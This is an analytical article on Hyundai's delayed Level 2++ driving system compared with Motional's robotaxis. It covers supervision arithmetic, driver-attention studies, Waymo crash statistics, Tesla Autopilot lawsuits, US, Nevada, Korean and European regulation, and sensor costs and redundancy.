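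By the end of November, 105 cars had reached the three companies for conversion and inspection, and the ministry planned to put the first on the road on 30 November. *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026) describes a cautious start on main roads around a railway station, an industrial complex and one other district. Safety drivers are to stay aboard until mid-2027 to intervene in emergencies. The ministry wanted 120 cars in place by the end of the year and 200 by January.

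Lee's article doesn't specify which manoeuvres KATRI tested, why Hyundai failed or which software was involved. The software was very probably Atria. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Kia to Launch Autonomous Driving Demonstration Project in Gwangju* said in May that the group's cars in Gwangju would use it. At the September media day, 최 saw the vehicle intended for the project, an Ioniq 5 robotaxi. 42dot planned to use the project to check Level 4 technology built on Atria before putting it into other vehicles.

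The cars also need temporary permits. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority had just expanded its team for permit checks from two people to five. KATRI's evaluation may have been part of the permit process, which would explain why a single failure could stop the demonstrations.

This makes the result hard to interpret. A car can fail a permit test because of a serious driving error, but also because of a faulty sensor or a badly performed procedure, and Hyundai might fix either of those last two in a week. The car was also being tested for a Level 4 trial, and a system that falls short of that standard could still be adequate at Level 2++, where the owner catches its mistakes. And since Hyundai had announced the 2029 date almost three months earlier, the failure can't have caused the delay.

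The failed KATRI check still counts against the most optimistic reading of Park's account. Unlike the Seoul videos, which Hyundai chose, KATRI's verdict came from outside the company. If Atria had been close to ready and Hyundai had simply chosen to wait, its cars would probably have passed a state check for a trial with safety drivers aboard. One failure for unknown reasons is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as Chung's admission.

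The robotaxi runs Motional's system, so its success is little evidence of how good Hyundai's own software is. On the day that system began carrying the public in Las Vegas, Hyundai's entry in Gwangju, almost certainly running 42dot's software, wasn't cleared for its demonstrations.

### The dispute over Nvidia

Hyundai turned to Nvidia to gain time, but Jin reports that the delay raised concerns about its growing reliance on the supplier. That reliance already extends beyond driving, as the two companies also work together on AI data centres and on humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns.

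A carmaker that relies on another company's driving software risks losing control of something buyers increasingly care about. If Nvidia's software controls how a Hyundai drives, Nvidia influences when the car improves and what the improvement costs, and it can sell similar technology to Hyundai's competitors. Hyundai's cars would then have less to distinguish them from others.

Park replied that the partnership is "not about leaving our destiny entirely in their hands". He said Hyundai will design the technology jointly with Nvidia and use data from the Nvidia-equipped 2028 cars to train and refine Atria, the group's intended replacement for Nvidia's product.

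That could work if Hyundai can collect and freely use the data it needs. Park says it can, but the terms of the agreement aren't public. The reply also covers software better than hardware. Lee reported in September that Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional are standardising their sensors around Hyperion 10, Nvidia's reference design. Common sensors make it easier to reuse data from one car in another, but they also mean the cars could still follow Nvidia's design even if Atria replaces Nvidia's driving software in 2029.

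Other critics worry more about time. An auto-industry official told Lee in December that relying on Nvidia for now was pragmatic, but that foreign competitors could make bigger advances in the meantime. The same official thought Hyundai's factories and worldwide sales network could help it roll out a good system quickly once it had one. 황 (2026), in *'박민우 체제' 반년···현대차, 엔비디아로 먼저 달리고 '아트리아'로 승부 본다*, also reports concerns that 2029 is too late to narrow the gap.

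The alternatives to working with Nvidia were probably worse. Hyundai would have had to either release Atria before Park thought it was ready or sell no hands-free city driving until late 2029, and neither would have helped it catch up with Tesla.

The harder decision, whether to replace Nvidia's software with Atria, comes in 2029. By then Hyundai's customers may have driven with Nvidia's software for a year, and Atria will have to be at least as good for the group to switch without annoying them. If it isn't, the easy choice will be to extend the arrangement with Nvidia, but then Hyundai will have concentrated its engineers on a system it doesn't use.

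## What each system must prove before release

Unnamed experts cited by The Korea Daily say a robotaxi can in some ways be easier to develop than a city-driving system for private cars, because it works in a restricted area where developers can train it intensively on the local roads and traffic systems. The restricted area does reduce the number of roads the software has to know. But the two products also differ greatly in how often their software is allowed to fail, which the experts' reasoning leaves out.

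### What a supervising driver is worth

Call an error critical if it would cause a crash unless someone or something intervened. For a car with a supervising driver, the arithmetic is then short:

crash rate = critical errors per mile × chance that the driver misses one

Suppose a car's software makes one critical error every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to catch one in every 1,000 of those errors. The car would crash once every million miles. Without the driver, it would crash once every 1,000 miles. These are round numbers for illustration.

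A robotaxi has to reach one crash per million miles by itself, so its driving system and fallback together have to be a thousand times more reliable than the Level 2++ software in the example. The fallback can be a separate emergency brake, a duplicate computer, or a controlled stop when the software detects that it is in trouble. It can catch some errors, and boredom doesn't affect it as it can a human driver. But it may fail for the same reason as the main system, for example if low sun blinds the cameras that both depend on.

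A company can gain part of that factor by choosing where its cars drive. The error rate is an average over all the roads a car uses, and some roads are much worse than others. If nine-tenths of the critical errors happen at a few awkward junctions and highway ramps, a robotaxi company can avoid those places and cut its error rate about tenfold without changing the software. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from better driving and better fallback on the streets it still serves.

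The robotaxi's reliability is also much harder to measure. Test cars that make a critical error every 1,000 miles will make about 100 errors in 100,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. If the cars crash once per million miles, a company would need 100 million miles for an equally good estimate.

### Attention and rare errors

The formula's weakness is that its two factors affect each other. Someone who drives the car in the example 10,000 miles a year would have to intervene about ten times. If engineers make the software ten times better, the driver has to intervene only about once a year, and may learn from the long stretches without problems to stop watching the road.

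| Critical errors | Errors the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 2 |

Better software brings its full benefit only if the driver stays as alert as before. If the software makes a tenth as many errors but the driver is ten times as likely to miss each one, the car crashes as often as it did before. If the driver's attention gets worse than that, the car crashes more often.

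There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention during hands-off Level 2 driving. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a study of warning sounds, summarises earlier experiments in which drivers' gaze wandered more and they looked less often at the places that matter for safety. Part of the cause may be physical. A person who steers has to look where the car is going, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how this link between eyes and hands breaks down when the car steers itself.

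In one field trial, 14 people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car had Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, which monitors the direction of the driver's head. They covered 5,514 miles with the system on, and it handed control back to them 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. Immediately after a handover, the share of their glances that went to the road fell from 83% to 68%. They were probably checking the display to find out what had happened, but they were looking away just when they had to drive. The car had warned them in these cases, whereas a critical error can come without any warning.

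Drivers' habits also change over weeks. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed volunteers for four weeks in Volvos with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Two of the three groups became more likely to look away and handle something else as the trial went on, and the third was highly distracted from the start.

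Reminders help less than one might hope, because a driver who learns their timing can do something else in between. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only with a steering-wheel sensor that registered the driver's hands. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the drivers soon learned when to expect the reminders.

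*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) surveyed about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports a more worrying IIHS finding that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT users.

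Most of this evidence comes from highways or from systems less capable than Level 2++, but one experiment on city driving is more reassuring. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 45 people took the same automated drive five times, and only one of two groups encountered the system's limits. Both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, and the figure didn't change significantly from the first drive to the fifth. Busy streets may hold people's attention better than an empty highway does. But owners take far more than five drives a year, and people in an experiment know they are being studied.

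None of these studies measures the chance that a driver misses a critical error, which the formula requires. A driver who looks away a fifth of the time won't necessarily miss a fifth of the errors, because most glances are short and many errors take a few seconds to become dangerous. Still, one miss in 1,000 is a demanding standard. A driver who is reading a message during one critical error in 100 may miss ten times as many as that standard allows.

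The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. The driver in Texas was searching for navigation information on the car's screen, and the driver in Pennsylvania was impaired and had been using a phone.

Good road tests therefore aren't enough for Hyundai to release a Level 2++ car. Its test drivers are paid to watch for the software's errors. They can measure how often those errors happen, but not how often an ordinary owner will miss them after six months with the car.

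### What a million miles can prove

A robotaxi company doesn't have to worry about such an owner, but it must show that serious crashes are very rare. Motional's best-known evidence is its million autonomous miles in Las Vegas. Statisticians can assess such records with the "rule of three", under which the 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that hasn't happened in n miles is about 3/n per mile.

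The rule assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, almost exactly 3. If the rate were above 3/n, n miles of driving would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time.

Even if all the miles in Motional's figure were driverless, with the same software and no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be three per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. The US average is close to one per 100 million. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, estimates 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities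 Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

A car about 270 times as deadly as average traffic could therefore still drive a million miles without a death. Average traffic would do so about 99 times in 100. Motional's total can't show whether its cars are more or less likely than average traffic to have a fatal crash.

A million miles provides better evidence about more common events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi drove a million miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 per million miles, slightly below the human rate. Motional's total mileage can't be used even for this comparison because it includes supervised miles.

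A fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the 2025 average. One death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company says this is still too few for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. A new service can't drive nearly that far before it opens, so it has to rely on simulation, closed-course tests and an argument like Motional's safety case, then test that argument on the road after opening.

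### The record of a large driverless fleet

Waymo's is the only driverless fleet with enough published miles for a serious comparison with human drivers. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, written by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

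Waymo has since applied the same methods to its miles up to June 2026, leaving out freeways:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

An operator's analysis of its own cars needs an outside check, and IIHS published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that US law requires operators to file. Many of these describe bumps too trivial for an ordinary driver to report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human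 drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but that proves little. Human drivers on these roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and at that rate a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

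Other people caused many of the 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five and possibly in five more, or one crash every 5 to 10 million miles. If a Level 2++ car makes a critical error every 1,000 miles, its driver could miss no more than one in 5,000 to 10,000 of those errors to match that rate.

That estimate depends on descriptions that the operators write. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven that way, because it tended to follow the operator's wording. Human readers may do better, but they worked from the same texts.

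Jang also objects that a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and about half of the driverless crashes in his data involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, against 66% of the human ones. When he counted only robotaxis with people inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. His objection concerns how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, show about the same reduction. The reply is convincing about the direction of the result, but the exact size of the injury reduction is less certain.

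The choice of human benchmark also matters. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS arrive at 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for injuries not reported to the police, while the IIHS researchers did neither. Waymo's injury crash rate is still well below the human benchmark in both comparisons, by 90% on its own figures and 76% on those of IIHS, though the two cover different years.

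Quartz (2026) relays a different complaint, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo does map its roads beforehand, and Level 4 in practice means keeping to chosen roads. The cars also use some freeways, but Waymo says its mileage there is still limited and leaves it out of the comparison. The figures show that a driverless car can outperform average human drivers within a chosen operating domain, but they aren't evidence about a car that has to go wherever its owner wants.

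The results are also not evidence about Motional. Teoh and colleagues warn that they may not apply to other companies. Their data include 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, but Cruise had no published mileage, so its crash rate could not be calculated. Cruise had also judged its cars ready to run without drivers, but it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

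### Is Level 4 easier?

Motional could keep its robotaxis off any street that its software handled badly, but Hyundai can't restrict its customers' cars in the same way. Hyundai also has to keep those customers alert, a problem that Motional doesn't have and that better software may make worse.

A small fleet also makes a launch easier. At one crash per million miles, two dozen robotaxis that each drive 30,000 miles a year would together average fewer than one crash a year. If Hyundai sold 100,000 Level 2++ cars and each drove 10,000 miles a year with the system on, they would have about 1,000 crashes a year at the same rate. With a small fleet, Motional can discover a flaw while few people are exposed to it and take the fleet off the road the same day.

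On any given street, though, Level 4 is about a thousand times harder in the example. The experts' claim therefore can't mean that Motional's software falls short of Level 2++ on familiar roads. If it is fit to drive the Strip with nobody at the wheel, it makes far fewer critical errors there than would be acceptable in a supervised car. Motional hasn't shown how often the same software would make such errors on a back road in Ohio or a hillside street in Busan.

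## Who is responsible for the driving, and what the law requires

The driver of a Level 2++ car is supposed to supervise it and is generally responsible for a crash. A robotaxi has no driver, so the manufacturer or the operator is responsible. The experts in The Korea Daily treat liability as one of the main differences between the two levels.

Liability doesn't explain why Hyundai released robotaxis first. If customers carry the risk at Level 2++, Hyundai should find that system easier to release than a robotaxi, whose mistakes it has to pay for. Liability also can't have kept Motional's software out of privately owned Ioniq 5s, since asking owners to supervise the software would move responsibility away from the company.

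In US courts, a carmaker's liability risk at Level 2++ is greater than the simple rule suggests, but probably not by enough to explain the delay.

### Who pays after a crash

People who use driver assistance generally have similar responsibilities to those driving without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. A driver who lets the system run into a parked car therefore has much the same responsibility as one who steered into it.

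An injured person can also sue the manufacturer, typically by arguing that the system was defective or that advertising led the driver to trust it too much. A jury may then assign the driver and the manufacturer each a percentage of the fault. The driver's duty to supervise reduces the manufacturer's share but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

If a robotaxi causes a crash, there is no driver to share the liability, so it would fall on one or more of the companies involved. In Las Vegas, Motional supplies and runs the driving system, Hyundai builds the car and Uber sells the ride. Other road users cause many robotaxi crashes, as Waymo's record shows, so these companies wouldn't pay for every one.

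### Tesla in court

The best-known test of the rule came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

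In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jurors awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages shared between them. McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs.

The jury put most of the blame on the driver, McGee, but Tesla still faces about $243 million in damages. More than four-fifths of that is punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company's conduct, so McGee's larger share of the fault did little to reduce the amount.

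Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, where it was still pending in the summer. Several outside groups filed briefs on Tesla's side in July:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.
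- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, objects that the verdict would create a duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.
- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

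Punitive damages of three times the compensation would be about $128 million, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would still owe more than $42 million for one crash. It would avoid paying only if the court also rejected the finding that it was partly at fault.

Two other cases settled this year. One involved Full Self-Driving, the Tesla system closest to what Hyundai plans for 2028. In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Model Y using the system struck and killed her, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and settled on undisclosed terms.

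The other case came from a crash in California in February 2023, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla settled confidentially before the trial. In 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed information but allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. He found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and held that the family could sue over public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

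"Plausibly" matters because the judge was deciding whether a jury should hear the claim, not whether it was true. Settlements don't show whether it was true either, since a company may pay to end a weak case as well as a strong one. Because the terms are secret, outsiders also can't work out what an average crash costs Tesla.

### The size of the risk

The best argument that liability delayed Hyundai's Level 2++ cars is that they would far outnumber its robotaxis, so even a small share of the liability for their crashes could be the bigger risk. In the earlier example, 100,000 Level 2++ cars had about 1,000 crashes a year, while two dozen robotaxis had fewer than one. If Hyundai paid for just one in every 1,000 of the Level 2++ cars' crashes, it would pay for about one crash a year, which is more than if it took full responsibility for the robotaxis.

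I don't think this rescues the explanation, though.

Sales revenue also grows with the number of cars, and Tesla has kept selling its system through years of lawsuits. Hyundai announced its 2028 and 2029 dates 13 months after the Miami verdict, so the prospect of such verdicts evidently hasn't made it abandon plans to sell Level 2++.

The cases give some support to Park's reluctance to release a half-finished system. After Judge Bloom's ruling, the lawyer for Angulo and Benavides' estate said Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". A carmaker that releases a system against its own engineers' advice would give the next plaintiff a stronger version of that argument. But this legal risk doesn't explain why Hyundai hadn't finished the system.

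### Names and advertising

Regulators can also act against a carmaker for how it describes a supervised system, even if no one has crashed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over marketing that used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

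In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that this marketing broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department softened the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name from its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

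Tesla also faces class actions by customers who say it deceived them about what its cars could do. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up these class actions, arguing that nothing shows every class member saw the statement at issue.

Hyundai can easily avoid most of this trouble by choosing a modest name and keeping its executives from promising too much, neither of which takes two years.

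### What US federal law requires

Hyundai needs no federal approval before it sells a Level 2++ system in the United States. Motional needed none for its driverless Ioniq 5 either, provided the car met the ordinary federal safety standards. The robotaxi did need a state permit, and its reporting requirements are heavier.

| | Level 2++ car sold to the public | Driverless robotaxi in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
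| Federal approval before launch | None | None, if the car meets federal standards |
| Federal safety standards | Manufacturer certifies the car | Manufacturer certifies the car |
| Permit to carry paying passengers | Not applicable to private driving | Nevada Transportation Authority |
| Crashes to report to the federal regulator | Serious ones | Serious ones and many minor ones |
| Changing where the system works | Manufacturer decides | Nevada has to approve |

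Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, a system called self-certification. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy head, said in early 2021 that, unlike many other countries, the US doesn't issue permits for vehicles before they go on sale. The standards cover only a relatively small part of a car, but no part of the car may pose an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA enforces that general rule after vehicles go on sale, by investigating possible defects and requiring recalls.

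A vehicle that can't meet the standards needs an exemption. NHTSA can grant one on several grounds, such as making a new safety feature easier to develop or test. Exemptions matter most for robotaxis built without normal controls. In June the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Motional needed such changes less because it started from a production car with a steering wheel and pedals.

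Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on federal rules for how driverless cars behave in traffic. For now, each company decides whether its driving software is good enough, and the government intervenes if it turns out not to be.

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving shows how that works at Level 2. The agency opened it in 2024 after crashes including Story's, and this year raised it to an engineering analysis, a more intensive stage. The agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect when glare, dust or fog has impaired its cameras, or may warn the driver too late. In crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency can treat such a failure as a possible defect in the car even though the driver has a duty to supervise.

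### Crash reports

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. For Level 2, a crash is serious enough if it involves a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The company must report within five days of hearing of the crash.

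For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report within five days any crash that requires a vehicle to be towed. They report less serious crashes with property damage monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck something. NHTSA rejected a request to drop Level 2 from the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

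The order can miss crashes involving Level 2 cars. An operator like Motional knows almost at once when one of its cars has crashed, but a carmaker may never learn of a crash in a car it has sold unless the owner gets in touch or the car transmits the data. NHTSA therefore warns against comparing companies by their number of reports. If Hyundai's 2028 cars send back the data that Park wants for training Atria, Hyundai will probably learn of more crashes, and have to report more, than a carmaker whose cars transmit less data. This extra reporting is a small burden compared with the permits a robotaxi needs.

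### Nevada's permits

States regulate how vehicles operate on their roads, and Nevada has a separate licensing system for companies that carry paying passengers in driverless cars. The Nevada Transportation Authority runs that system under Chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes. The state's motor vehicle department oversees testing, and companies must report any traffic incident to it within 10 days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*.

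On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners unanimously approved three applications for Clark County, which contains Las Vegas. For the first 12 months after each permit is issued, Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars, Waymo up to 1,000 and Aviari Services up to 1,000 (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). These limits add up to the reported ceiling of 7,000.

Aviari is a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026). Nakamura (2026) describes Uber's 1,000 cars as operating through its partnerships with Motional and Zoox. Motional's limit is therefore at most 1,000 cars, possibly shared with Zoox, and not 7,000. Its launch fleet is far below both figures.

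The ceiling reflects what the companies requested, not a forecast or an official judgement of how many robotaxis Las Vegas can handle. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Tesla shows a request for up to 5,000 cars, and the authority's notice for Waymo shows a request for 1,000. The commissioners granted both requests.

Nevada's interim order of 27 July allowed Tesla only 10 cars, limited them to the Strip and to 45 mph, and barred airport pick-ups, according to The Next Web's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10*. Fortune (2026) adds that the order required human supervision, although Tesla was already running some cars in Austin without a monitor aboard. Tesla received full approval less than four weeks later.

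Before carrying passengers, permit holders must provide inspection documents, proof of insurance, their fares and details of their apps. They must also give emergency services a 24-hour contact, report crashes and keep maintenance records. To serve the main airport, they also need authorisation from the county's aviation department. They need the authority's approval before changing their approved operating domain or the boundary of their service area.

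No part of this system applies to someone driving a Level 2++ Hyundai to work. Robotaxis had to meet more legal requirements in the United States than the personal cars do, so US regulation can't explain why the robotaxis came first any better than liability can.

### South Korea and Europe

Hyundai also sells cars in markets with stricter rules than the United States. In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, sets requirements for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, including how they check that the driver is still engaged. In South Korea, as in the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, but they do so against Korean standards.

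European approval could affect the date for Atria, since Hyundai has set aside 2029 to prepare for certification abroad, and a European authority could ask for changes or refuse. The United States has no federal certificate to wait for, so the American part of that work must be Hyundai's own testing and paperwork.

That doesn't explain the two-year delay, because every carmaker that sells in Europe needs approval there, and Hyundai could launch Atria elsewhere while it waited. Regulation wasn't among the reasons Park gave in September. Lee does blame strict domestic rules for Korea's technology lagging behind China's, but doesn't say they prevent the sale of a finished system. If Atria were ready, Hyundai could sell it in the United States as soon as it was willing to certify the car and take responsibility for the result.

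## Sensors and the price of the car

The Korea Daily calls price the "most realistic barrier" to bringing Hyundai's robotaxi technology to its personal cars. Motional's Ioniq 5 robotaxi carries more than 30 sensors, and an unnamed industry insider told the newspaper that a high-performance lidar still costs millions of won, too much for a carmaker to put several on a mass-market car. Households probably wouldn't pay for everything the robotaxi carries, but a supervised car doesn't need all of it. The lidars in ordinary cars also now cost far less than the insider suggests.

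### The two sets of hardware

Nuno-Whelan (2021), who ran hardware at Motional at the time, described the robotaxi's sensors in *How Motional Built Our Next-Generation Robotaxi in Less Than a Year*. Long-range lidar covers the full circle around the car and reaches up to 300 metres down the road, while short-range lidar covers the area close to the car. The car also has long- and short-range radar, cameras with several kinds of lens, and a system that cleans dirty sensors with air and water.

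The personal cars due in 2028 are based on Nvidia's Hyperion 10 design. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving* says carmakers can adopt the sensor set or adapt it. Hyundai is adapting it. Jin reports that the first cars won't have lidar because of its cost, although Hyundai is considering lidar for Level 3.

| | Motional's robotaxi | Full Hyperion 10 set | First Hyundai cars on Hyperion 10 |
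|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Several types | 14 outside, 4 inside | Yes |
| Radar | Long- and short-range | 9 | Yes |
| Lidar | Long- and short-range | 1 | None |
| Ultrasonic sensors | Not listed | 12 | Yes |
| Main computer | Motional gives no chip details | Two Nvidia Thor chips | Not announced |
| Backup for steering and braking | Duplicate systems | Not part of the set | The driver |

Counting sensors is a poor way to compare costs, because a personal car could have more sensors than the robotaxi and still be much cheaper. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Hyperion* lists 36 exterior sensors on a full Hyperion 10 car, most of them cameras and ultrasonic sensors, which carmakers have fitted to ordinary cars for years. The costly parts are lidar, computing and the duplicate systems.

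Factory assembly isn't the obstacle either. Hyundai already builds the robotaxi, sensors included, at its innovation centre in Singapore.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness, so it is the only sensor on the car that can tell a red light from a green one. But its image is flat, so the software has to infer distances. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*, Major names depth estimation as a weakness of cameras. Cameras also do worse in low light, and glare can blind them.

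Lidar measures distance directly by timing the echo of each laser pulse. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach a car 30 metres away and return. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional "point cloud".

Lidar points spread out with distance. If neighbouring beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they land 26 cm apart at 150 metres and 52 cm apart at 300 metres. A pedestrian who reflects about a dozen beams at 150 metres reflects perhaps three at 300 metres, enough to show that something is there but not what it is. This explains how lidar can lose its advantage beyond 150 metres, as Major (2023) writes in *Rethinking the Role of Radars as Robotaxis Mature*, even though Motional's lidar has twice that range. Heavy rain and fog also scatter the pulses.

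Radar does the same job with radio waves, which pass through fog and work in the dark. It also measures speed directly, because waves that bounce off an approaching car return at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a car approaching at 45 mph shifts the signal by about 10 kilohertz. With cameras, the car has to work out the same speed from a series of images. Major gives the example of turning left across traffic without a green arrow, when the car needs to know the speed of oncoming vehicles immediately.

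Radar gives a blurry outline and measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object, so a car crossing directly in front produces almost no Doppler shift. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound and work over only a few metres, so they are useful mainly for parking and other slow manoeuvres.

### Why a car without a driver needs spares

When a camera fails, a robotaxi has no driver to fall back on, only its other equipment.

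If two sensing systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both systems, such as low sun shining into two cameras, both will fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. A third camera facing the same way would help little, but a radar would help more because sunlight doesn't affect it.

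This is why robotaxis combine different types of sensor instead of just adding more of one. Major gives the example of a robotaxi that loses its long-range lidar but can still drive safely with radar, cameras and short-range lidar.

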